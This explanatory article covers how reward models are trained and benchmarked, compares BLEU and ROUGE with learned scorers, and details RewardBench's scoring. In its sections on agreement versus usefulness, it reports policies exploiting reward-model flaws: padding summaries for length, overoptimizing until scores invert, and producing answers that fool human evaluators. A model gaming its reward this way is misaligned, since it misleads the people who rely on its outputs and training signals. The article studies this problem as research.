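# Testing whether reward models pick the outputs people prefer: from BLEU and ROUGE to reward-model benchmarks

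## What a reward model does and what a test of it must show

A reward model is a trained scorer that stands in for human judgment when developers train a language model or choose among its answers. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which should be higher for answers people would prefer. Most reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, the reward model learns to predict their comparisons, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace RLHF to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers what people want from what they choose. They credit a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularizing the present form of RLHF.

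For years, researchers published careful evaluations of finished language models but very little about the reward models used to train them. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, to fill that gap, and many others have followed. BLEU and ROUGE are much older automatic scores from machine translation and summarization. They count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text written by a person. Readers can easily misunderstand how these scores relate to reward models and to reward-model benchmarks.

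### Preference pairs

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg for a runny yolk. Answer A is "About six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water so it stops cooking." Answer B is "Eggs are a great source of protein! Boiling times vary, so consider checking a recipe." Most people would pick A. A preference pair records that choice as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

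A preference pair records only that answer A was chosen over answer B. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer need not be correct, since both answers may be wrong and one merely less so.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, collected such pairs for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. They hired 40 contractors based on a screening test and had them rank model outputs for about 33,000 prompts. The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Other teams show two answers and offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", then usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer was preferred. For Llama 2, Meta used the strength to set a margin by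 which the better answer's score had to exceed the other's. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

The labels can come from people, a prompted language model or, in some domains, a program. For a mathematics problem, a program can mark a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. People often disagree about which output is better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gathered 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained their labellers closely, but the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

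### From comparisons to a score

The usual bridge from pairs to a single score is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assigns every answer a score r and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model scores answer A about the egg at 2.3 and answer B at 1.3, the gap is 1, and the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

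Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected)

If the labeller chose A and A's score is 1 higher than B's, the loss is about 0.31. If the labeller had chosen B, the same two scores would give a loss of about 1.31, and the correction would be nearly three times as strong. The loss is log 2, or 0.693, when the scores are equal, and it falls toward zero as the chosen answer's score rises further above the other's.

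Adding 100 to both scores does not change the result of either formula. The scale's zero therefore has no meaning, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, and a score of 2.3 by itself does not show that an answer is good. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores after training so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

In practice the scorer is a language model with a small extra layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token of the answer into one number. The method has changed little. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model with a linear predictor on top, trained for one pass over human preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry objective, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still treats the pairwise loss as standard. Results vary widely with the size of the model and the data. The reward model in *OR Else*, a frozen one-billion-parameter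 model with a small head trained on 8,000 pairs, ordered only 60–61% of its training pairs correctly.

People who work with the Bradley–Terry model treat it as a simplification, not a theory of human values. Slides for the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* list what it leaves out: preferences change over time, depend on framing, involve several qualities at once, and can form cycles. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no method that gives each output a single score can reproduce all three choices.

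Casper and colleagues give a case in which an evaluator compares answers honestly, but the reward model still scores the worse type of answer higher. Type A answers are always worth 1 to the evaluator. Type B answers look worth 10 in 40% of cases and worth nothing in the other 60%, because the evaluator overlooks their merit. Type A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them scores A about 0.4 higher than B, although B is worth at least 4 on average.

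### Three uses, and three kinds of scorer

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, does change it. In RLHF the language model under training goes by the name of the policy. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely, over and over with fresh answers. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point:

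R = r(prompt, answer) − β · log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for drift. One purpose of the penalty was to keep the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

The third use is labelling data for direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs. A reward model can supply the labels: sample several answers, mark a high scorer as chosen and a lower one as rejected. DPO then needs no reward model during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out why. For any reward there is a formula for the best policy under a drift penalty like the one above, and running the formula backwards recovers the reward from the policy:

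r(prompt, answer) = β · log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley–Terry loss can apply directly to the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reported results similar to or better than those of PPO-based methods. Every DPO-trained model also contains an implicit reward model, and Lambert and colleagues scored dozens of implicit and explicit reward models on RewardBench.

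All of this assumes a scalar reward model, which returns only a number. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to compare or rate answers. With a well-known prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, the judge writes a short explanation and then chooses the first assistant, the second, or a tie. A generative reward model also writes out its judgment, but its developers have trained it to judge answers.

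A scalar model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, but judges often do, which affects how each is tested. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had judges rate answers from 1 to 10. The judges tended to give several candidates the same rating, so the researchers awarded partial credit for ties. They also tried showing the judge all four candidates at once, and reported whichever method worked better for each model. Lambert writes that generative reward models tend to score lower than scalar ones on these evaluations. By mid-2025, the gap had closed among the top models on RewardBench 2, where a Gemini model used as a judge scored 77.2 and the best scalar model scored 76.7.

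### Agreement and usefulness

Whether a reward model agrees with people about a given set of answers is a separate question from whether using it produces better answers or a better policy, though the two are often confused. Agreement is easy to measure. The model scores both answers in preference pairs that were not used to train it, and its pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the answer people chose scores higher.

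A reward model's accuracy should be judged against how often people agree with one another. Lambert and colleagues put the maximum accuracy on some older test sets at 60 to 70%, because the people who labelled them disagreed so often. Stiennon and colleagues tested their larger reward model on news summaries, a kind of text it had not trained on, and it matched the labellers' choices 66.5% of the time. The labellers matched one another 66.9% of the time, so the model had almost no room to improve.

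Showing that a reward model is useful takes far more work, because someone has to train a policy and then judge what it writes. Fine-tuning one 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer took Stiennon and colleagues about 320 GPU-days. Casper and colleagues add that the outcome also depends on choices unrelated to the reward model, such as the algorithm, the settings and the amount of computation, so a poor policy does not prove that the reward model was poor. And if human approval is used both for training and for the final evaluation, an answer that fools people will pass both times.

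Agreement with human preferences on a test set does not guarantee that a reward model will be useful, because in use it scores different answers. The test set is a fixed sample, whereas best-of-N and PPO search for the answers that score highest, so they also favor answers the reward model overrates.

A reward model with high pairwise accuracy can still often pick a flawed answer from a large sample. For example, a model might order answers perfectly except that about one answer in a hundred has a flaw, such as an invented statistic, that makes its score far too high. About 2% of randomly drawn pairs would include a flawed answer, so pairwise accuracy would be at least 98%. But if the model picks the top scorer from 100 answers to one prompt, the chance that at least one has the flaw is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and whenever one does, the model picks a flawed one. With 16 answers, the chance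 is 15%. PPO can do worse than either, because it rewards flawed answers and so makes them more common than one in a hundred.

Flaws in real reward models are less clear-cut. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries. When the edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Policies trained with their reward models learned to write longer summaries, though people still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time after a correction for length. A policy optimized hard enough will exploit a bias like this one toward longer summaries. When the team optimized far enough against an earlier reward model, its scores ended up running opposite to people's preferences.

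The common remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes. Ouyang and colleagues describe a cycle in which labellers compare answers from the current best policy, a new reward model trains on those comparisons, and a new policy trains on that reward model. Most of their comparisons, however, came from models that had not yet been through PPO. A benchmark has no such cycle, so its answers come only from models that existed when its makers built it, and a policy in training may soon write quite differently from them.

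This probably explains a contrast that Malik and colleagues found. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers the models picked from 16 candidates, all written by a single fixed language model. With PPO, the scores helped identify weak reward models but barely separated decent ones from good ones. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training.

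### Where BLEU and ROUGE fit

BLEU and ROUGE score a translation or summary by measuring its overlap with a reference. A reward-model benchmark, such as RewardBench, instead evaluates a model that scores texts. It runs the reward model on a set of answers with known labels and reports the share that the model got right. Because BLEU evaluates texts and RewardBench evaluates reward models, it makes little sense to ask which is the better measure.

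BLEU cannot grade a scalar reward model, because the model outputs a number such as 2.3 and no text to compare with a reference. A generative reward model does write text, and BLEU could measure how closely the wording of its critique matches a reference critique. But a critique can match the reference almost word for word and still name the wrong output as the better one.

To compare ROUGE and a reward model fairly, we score the same pairs of answers with both and count how often each gives the higher score to the answer the person chose. Stiennon and colleagues did this with pairs of summaries from a policy they had trained on human feedback. Their reward models matched the labellers' choices 62% of the time, and ROUGE matched them about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

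## How well BLEU and ROUGE predict human preference

ROUGE did no better than chance on those summaries, perhaps because counting shared words is a poor way to compare texts, or because the reference was the wrong text to compare with. Critics of BLEU and ROUGE often fail to separate these two explanations. Separating them helps explain how ROUGE could fail on Reddit summaries in 2020 while BLEU, an even older metric, came close to matching two strong reward models on chatbot answers in 2025.

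### The formulas

Both metrics count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. "Take two tablets" contains three 1-grams, two 2-grams and one 3-gram.

BLEU measures precision, the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Repeating a matching word can inflate plain precision. If the reference is "take two tablets daily with food", the answer "daily daily daily daily daily daily" would have perfect 1-gram precision. BLEU prevents this by clipping, which counts each n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Clipping lowers this answer's 1-gram precision to 1/6. With several references, the limit is the highest count in any one of them.

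p_n = clipped n-gram matches / number of n-grams in the answer

BLEU-4 = BP · (p_1 · p_2 · p_3 · p_4)^(1/4)

BP is the brevity penalty, which keeps very short answers from scoring well on precision alone. For an answer of c words and a closest reference of r words,

BP = 1 if c > r, otherwise e^(1 − r/c)

Every n-gram in "take two tablets daily" matches the reference, so all four precisions are 1. But the answer has four words and the reference has six, so the brevity penalty (BP) is e^(−0.5) and the BLEU-4 score is 0.61.

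ROUGE started from recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that turn up in the answer. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, describe it this way:

ROUGE-N recall = n-grams shared with the reference / number of n-grams in the reference

An answer can raise its recall simply by getting longer, so many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) defines ROUGE-L, the other common variant, as an F1 score. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

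P = LCS / words in the answer, R = LCS / words in the reference, ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

### Where counting goes wrong

Suppose the reference is again "take two tablets daily with food", and the question is how to take a medicine. The answer "take two tablets daily without food" shares five of six 1-grams with it, three of five 2-grams, two of four 3-grams and one of three 4-grams. The product of those fractions is 1/12, and its fourth root is 0.54. The ROUGE-1 recall is 5/6, or 0.83. Here are the scores for that answer and five others:

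| Answer | Correct? | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take two tablets daily without food | no | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| take ten tablets daily with food | no | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| take two tablets daily with whisky | no | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| take two tablets daily with meals | yes | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| take two tablets with food daily | yes | 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
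| swallow a pair of pills each day at mealtimes | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last answer gets zero because it shares no words with the reference. This instruction can be worded well in many ways, and a single reference covers only one. If a second reference used the wording about pills, the paraphrase would score 1.

A different fault produces the 0.54 for "without food". BLEU weights every n-gram equally, so a word that reverses the instruction lowers the score no more than a harmless synonym in the same place. A word's position affects the score more than its meaning does, because a change in the middle of the sentence breaks several of the longer n-grams, while a change to the last word breaks only one of each length. "With whisky" therefore scores higher than "without food" and the same as "with meals".

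BLEU and ROUGE don't measure whether an answer is true or safe. If the reference gave the wrong drug dose, an answer that repeated it would score higher than an otherwise identical answer with the right dose.

The zero for "take two tablets with food daily" is partly an artifact of how BLEU is calculated. BLEU multiplies its fractions together, so the score is zero when no run of four words matches. This rarely happens across whole documents or test sets, which BLEU was designed to score, and people who apply it to single answers usually smooth the counts. Adding one to the top and bottom of each fraction raises this correct answer to 0.51, but it also raises "without food" to 0.64.

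Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators*, list much the same failures: high scores for texts with opposite meanings, low scores for paraphrases, and high scores for scrambled sentences. Scrambling affects ROUGE-1 most. Reversing the whole reference, to "food with daily tablets two take", still gives a ROUGE-1 recall of 1. BLEU's longer n-grams penalize that reversal, but Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, point out that a translation with its phrases in an odd order can still get a similar BLEU score. They add that BLEU cannot distinguish a harmless phrase from a critical mistake when neither occurs in the reference.

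Learned scorers can do better on these points. Stiennon and colleagues reversed the roles of the people in summaries, which leaves most of the words in place. Their larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. They also shuffled the first three sentences of a post, which hardly affects ROUGE, and the reward model scored the original order higher in about three cases out of four.

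Kané and colleagues also measured how closely the metrics correlate with people's ratings of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The correlation was 0.47 for ROUGE and 0.31 for BLEU. A language model fine-tuned to predict sentence similarity reached 0.92, but it was trained on examples from the same benchmark. In two further tests, one on contradictions and one on corrupted sentences, BLEU's rank correlations were 0.47 and 0.22, while the fine-tuned model's were both above 0.7. The paper's text and captions are inconsistent about which result belongs to which test. These tests all concern similarity of meaning, which is narrower than preference, because two answers can mean the same thing even when one is better written.

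BERTScore matches words more loosely. It uses a language model to turn each word into a vector that depends on the surrounding words, pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text, and combines the similarities. "Pills" can then match "tablets", so the paraphrase no longer gets zero. But BERTScore still measures closeness to a reference. The vectors for "with" and "without" may well be close because the two words appear in similar contexts, and the wrong answer would then keep a high score.

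### The record on summaries and translations

ROUGE has a better reputation for ranking whole systems than for ranking single texts. If two summarizers each summarize a thousand articles, chance word matches and misses largely cancel out, so the one that covers the right content tends to get the higher average score. A reward model has the harder task of ranking several answers to the same prompt.

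Böhm and colleagues tested the metrics on that harder task, using 500 news articles with five summaries each, one written by a person and four by summarization systems. Five crowd workers rated the overall quality of each summary. Across the 2,500 summaries, the rank correlation with the average rating was 0.26 to 0.29 for the ROUGE variants and 0.26 to 0.32 for the BLEU variants. The researchers called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and it was among the top two for its article. Only about 40% of the summaries identified as good using ROUGE or BLEU met that standard.

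Better word representations did not help much. When the researchers used BERT, a language model, to turn each summary and its reference into vectors, the similarity between the vectors correlated with the human ratings at 0.31, about the same as BLEU-4. The correlation rose to 0.51 when they put a small network on top of the same BERT model, trained it on the ratings with a pairwise loss, and gave it the article instead of the reference. The gain may come from training on the ratings, from using the article, or from both.

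They also trained one summarizer twice, once with ROUGE as the reward and once with the learned scorer. Three people compared the resulting summaries on 20 articles. They rated the summary from the learned-scorer version higher on 75% of the articles and the one from the ROUGE version higher on 15%. The ROUGE version had the better ROUGE-1 score, 40.9 against 39.2. Twenty articles is a small sample, but the difference in average rating, 2.20 against 1.75 on a three-point scale, was statistically significant.

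Stiennon and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model at the same sampling temperature, so a metric could not do well merely by telling a good model from a bad one. This table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method matched a labeller's choice, for summaries from three different models:

| Method | 1.3B model, no human feedback | 6.7B model, no human feedback | 6.7B model trained on human feedback |
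|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 68.6 | 70.8 | 60.4 |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8 | 69.7 | 62.3 |
| ROUGE | 57.7 | 56.9 | 49.9 |
| Pick the longer summary | 54.4 | 56.9 | 55.8 |
| Pick the one that copies more of the post | 58.0 | 56.4 | 52.7 |

For summaries from the two models trained without human feedback, ROUGE picked the one people preferred about 57% of the time, which is above chance but no better than picking the one that copied more from the post. ROUGE fell to chance on summaries from the model trained with human feedback. People also found these summaries harder to tell apart, and labellers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. The reward model was also less accurate on them, but it stayed above chance.

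The references probably explain much of ROUGE's drop. They were short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and people usually preferred the feedback-trained model's summaries to them. When a summary is better than the reference, being closer to the reference is no longer a sign of quality. Stiennon and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that the feedback-trained models scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the models trained without feedback, whose summaries people liked less.

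Their news data shows how poor a reference can be. Labellers gave the first three sentences of an article an average score of 6.23 out of 7, and the official reference summary 5.54. The researchers examined 20 cases where labellers strongly preferred the opening sentences. The reference left out a key point in 13 of them and included information not in the article in 10. The references were "highlights" from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. A summary faithful to the article could lose ROUGE points for leaving out information that was only in the reference.

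Stiennon and colleagues tried best-of-N selection with up to 2,048 summaries per post. When they selected by ROUGE, quality as judged by people peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they selected by any of the reward models they tried.

BLEU also matched human judgments poorly in translation. Shu and colleagues recount an earlier finding that, among only the top systems in a 2019 translation evaluation, nearly all automatic metrics had zero or negative correlation with human judgments, and BLEU did worse than several competitors. In their own experiment, they compared BLEU as a training reward with BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings of translations. On Japanese to English, training on BLEURT cut the BLEU score from 28.8 to 20.8, but crowd workers judged that the new translations conveyed the meaning about as well, rating them better in 26% of cases, worse in 29%, and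 tied in the rest.

This is good evidence that BLEU can fall a lot without translations getting worse, but weaker evidence that BLEU is a bad reward. Across the three language pairs that workers judged, the BLEU-trained models conveyed the meaning better than the starting models in 26% of cases and worse in 16%. The BLEURT-trained models were better in 24% and worse in 22%. They did slightly better than the BLEU-trained models when workers compared the two directly, 27% to 23%, but each comparison covered only about 150 translations.

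### BLEU with strong references

The case for BLEU comes from Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*. They took conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers, and removed ties and very short or very long texts. The prompts had no reference answers, so the researchers asked other language models to write some. For each of 889 pairs, they checked whether the user had chosen the answer with the higher BLEU score.

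| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Pick the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by strong models | 74.2% |
| 8-billion-parameter reward model | 76.7% |
| 27-billion-parameter reward model | 77.6% |

The paper gives 75.6% for the 27-billion-parameter model in the introduction but 77.6% in the results section. The second figure is more likely to be right, since it appears with the other measurements and puts the larger model ahead of the smaller one. If so, BLEU trails the larger model by 3.4 points instead of 1.4. With 889 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could explain much of the gap between BLEU and the smaller reward model, but it could hardly explain the nine-point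 gap between BLEU and picking the longer answer.

Most of BLEU's success here depends on who wrote the reference. With the same formula and the same pairs, BLEU did worse than length alone when a very small model wrote the reference, while a reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet added more than 11 points. The chatbot answers came from a dataset published in 2023, and the best references came from models released a year or two later. Such a reference will usually be better than both answers, so the answer closer to it is likely to be the better one. For the Reddit summaries, the reference was often worse than the summaries being compared.

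The Arena pairs were also easier to judge than the Reddit summaries. The two answers could come from chatbots of very different quality, and picking the longer one agreed with users 65% of the time. On the Reddit summaries, picking the longer one matched human preference only 54 to 57% of the time. BLEU's 74% and ROUGE's 57% therefore can't be used to compare the two metrics. On the Arena pairs, Chang and colleagues found that ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU.

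Word overlap with a good reference can reflect the quality of an answer. One user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The answer with the higher BLEU score shared the figure 6.1 and the Ukrainian and English headings with the reference, so the overlap showed that the answer was correct and followed the instruction. BLEU also seems to make different mistakes from a reward model, since an average of the two scores agreed with users more often than either score alone.

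However, a model that writes well does not always produce good references. Gemini 2.5 Pro's references were about 4.5 times as long as the chatbots' answers, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long, and agreement with users was lower with Gemini's. Across the models that supplied references, the correlation between this difference in length and agreement with users was −0.78. Chang and colleagues suggest that long texts contain so many unmatched n-grams that they outweigh the useful ones.

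BLEU did worst on mathematics and reasoning. The researchers sorted 18,219 Arena pairs by subject, using Claude's answers as references, and BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. They think BLEU does poorly on mathematics because the same result can be written in many ways. For example, "one half", "0.5" and "1/2" have no words in common. BLEU can also score a wrong solution too highly, because a solution that follows the standard steps but gets the last line wrong shares nearly all its n-grams with a correct one.

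### Training on word overlap

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as a reward in group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Earlier attempts to train on BLEU had been unstable and produced poor text. Chang and colleagues started from more capable models and trained on 5,000 prompts, with a mix of human-written and model-written references.

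These are average scores on four chat benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitating the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
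| Imitating the references, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

As a reward, BLEU beat random rewards by a wide margin and came within a few points of the reward model, slightly ahead of it on Llama. This is less surprising given the last row, where ordinary supervised training on the same references, run for the same number of steps, did as well as BLEU on Llama and better on both Qwen models. The researchers note that there is no strictly fair way to compare the two methods. Still, good references seem to improve a model whether it imitates them directly or is trained with BLEU as the reward.

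The choice of prompts mattered too. The 5,000 prompts were those on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. In a smaller run with 1,000 prompts, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 45.3 after training on the hardest prompts, 40.7 on random ones and 33.4 on the easiest, the last slightly below its starting score. Choosing prompts with low reward-model scores made little difference to training with the reward model.

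Two of the paper's authors also compared 120 pairs of answers, one from the BLEU-trained model and one from the model trained with a reward model, without knowing which was which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied in 67.5% of cases, the other in 52.5%. On an automatic fact-check, the BLEU-trained model scored higher on two of three sets of questions and similarly on the third.

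A metric can agree well with human preferences and still be a poor training reward. With Gemini's references, BLEU agreed with users on 69.5% of the Arena pairs, clearly better than length did. But a 7-billion-parameter model trained on BLEU with those references averaged 34.6, barely above its starting score of 34.3. Length may again be the reason, because Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens and the model could write at most 512 during training.

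Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, found overlap much less useful as a reward. They trained small Qwen models with GRPO on three collections of prompts and reference answers, one from a Reddit forum. GPT-4 rated the 3-billion-parameter model's answers 3.59 out of 5 before this training. Using ROUGE-L as the reward lowered the rating to 3.37, and using BERTScore lowered it to 3.49. Using PrefBERT, a small scorer trained on human ratings, raised it to 3.98.

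Here too the references look like the main problem. When the researchers trained the same model to imitate the references, its rating fell to 2.59. These models had already been instruction-tuned, and their own answers were better than many of the references. Chang and colleagues had started from Qwen models without that training, which had more to learn from their references. BERTScore's softer matching did not solve this problem, and on a 1.5-billion-parameter model it did even worse than ROUGE-L.

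Human ratings differed from GPT-4's. Four of the authors rated answers to 150 prompts, giving the ROUGE-trained model an average of 3.31, slightly above the untrained model's 3.21. A model trained with a conventional reward model, which GPT-4 had rated among the best, scored only 2.55. It had learned to write answers averaging 710 words, against 182 for the ROUGE-trained model, and the annotators found these long answers bloated. ROUGE-L gave a weak training signal, but it did not encourage long answers. The model trained with PrefBERT, which also compares answers with a reference, scored 3.36.

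### A small metric against large judges

BLEU and ROUGE are only the oldest automatic metrics. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that researchers working on metrics and on reward models are solving the same problem, and shows that the two groups seldom cite each other. To support the argument, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022, on RewardBench-M, a multilingual reward-model benchmark. Part of the benchmark tests whether a model picks whichever of two translations people rated higher. In the hard set, the two translations have similar human ratings.

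CometKiwi has 550 million parameters. Its rivals were the two best performers on that set, GPT-4o and Aya Expanse, a 32-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of pairs each got right:

| Translation | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 80 | 79 | 86 |
| English to German | 61 | 69 | 68 |
| Chinese to English | 77 | 76 | 59 |
| German to English | 71 | 62 | 59 |

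CometKiwi, the small metric, was best for translation into Chinese, one point behind the leader into German, and worst for both language pairs into English. Both large models date from 2024, so the result does not show how CometKiwi would compare with current ones. Gehrmann found something similar for summaries. A dedicated metric, trained to tell whether a summary's content comes from the article, had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, while none of the language models prompted as judges exceeded 0.50.

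CometKiwi is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations, and it reads the source sentence instead of a reference. It is much closer to a reward model than to BLEU, so its results do not support counting words. The experiment shows that a small scorer trained for one task can beat a large general one. Reward-model benchmarks should therefore include specialist metrics among their baselines.

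### Which faults a better reference can fix

More and better references can fix some of BLEU's problems. A paraphrase that scores zero against one reference may score well against five, and when the reference is better than both answers, closeness to it is a fair guide to quality. The Arena results show how much this can help, at least for everyday requests where the two answers differ noticeably.

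Adding more references cannot lower the n-gram precision of a wrong answer such as "Take two tablets daily without food" when the correct instruction is "with food", because extra references can only add matches. BLEU and ROUGE give every n-gram the same weight, which matters most where one word, number or step decides whether an answer is right. They are also least useful when a policy has become as good as whoever wrote its references, or when nobody can write a good reference. A reward model can score a new answer without a reference, though it may have other faults, such as favoring longer answers.

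BLEU is still useful as a baseline. On the Arena pairs, a reward model with 27 billion parameters beat string matching by 3.4 points and always picking the longer answer by 12.5. Whether an accuracy of 77% on another benchmark is impressive depends on how those two simple methods score on that benchmark.

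## Scoring rules: pairs, best of several answers, and confidence

A benchmark result such as 77% also depends on the rule used to grade a reward model's scores. The same model might get 80% when it has to rank the chosen answer above one rejected answer, but only about 57% when it has to rank that answer above three. Most rules ignore how far apart the scores are.

### Pairwise accuracy in RewardBench

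The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the first RewardBench in March 2024. It reports pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the model orders correctly, according to the launch announcement, *RewardBench* (2024). Random scores give an accuracy of about 50%.

The benchmark has 2,985 prompts, each with one pair of answers, in four sections:

| Section | Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
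|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | from a strong chatbot, or rated highly by GPT-4 | from a weaker chatbot, or rated poorly |
| Chat Hard | 456 | follows the instruction | often a polished answer to a slightly different instruction |
| Safety | 740 | declines a harmful request, or helps with a harmless one | helps with the harmful request, or refuses the harmless one |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | working code or a correct solution | code with a bug or a wrong solution |

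Lambert and colleagues took most of this material from existing evaluation sets and checked it by hand. They removed pairs in which both answers were wrong, but told checkers not to skip a pair just because the choice was hard, since that would make the test too easy. They discarded about 10% of the pairs drawn from MT-Bench. They also tried to keep reward models from identifying the better answer by its length. In one Chat subset, the stronger model's answers averaged 1,790 characters and the weaker model's 1,774.

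In the mathematics pairs, the chosen solutions are reference answers and the rejected ones come from a version of GPT-4, so a reward model could still score well by recognizing the style of a reference answer. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that the formats in the Reasoning section may allow such shortcuts.

The overall score is not the share of all pairs that the model got right. Each section counts equally, and a fifth section, made up of older preference test sets, counts half:

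score = (Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning + 0.5 · older sets) / 4.5

ArmoRM, the best model in the paper, scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2, 97.3 and 74.3 on the five sections, for an overall score of 89.0. Because the sections differ in size, one Chat pair affects the overall score about four times as much as the average Reasoning pair.

The paper lists no result on the older sets for some models and averages only the other four sections for their totals, which makes some comparisons misleading. Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 88.1 and a GPT-4 model scores 84.3, but only GPT-4's total includes the older sets. On the four sections they share, GPT-4 scores 85.9, which narrows the gap from 3.8 points to 2.2.

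An average can also hide a consistent error. Starling-RM-34B got 96.9% on Chat, but only 31.3% on a Chat Hard subset in which the rejected answer responds to a closely related instruction. Random scores would give 50%, so this reward model systematically gave higher scores to good answers to the wrong question. In Safety, a model that always scored refusals higher would get about 66%, because the chosen answer is a refusal or a similarly cautious reply in roughly two thirds of the pairs.

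### Why the top scores became crowded

Some of the pairs were easy from the start. In one Chat subset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers and Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, wrote the rejected ones. Of the 20 best open models in the paper, 18 scored above 90% on Chat. The two highest Chat scores among them, 99.4% and 98.3%, differ by four pairs. Chat Hard separated the same 20 models much better, with scores from 47% to 77%.

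Reward models also improved quickly. Starling-RM-34B led the leaderboard when Ai2 announced the benchmark, but it ranked fifth among open models in the paper's later table, almost eight points behind ArmoRM. A fixed set of pairs doesn't get harder as models improve, and once the best models get nearly every pair right, a few doubtful labels can decide their ranking.

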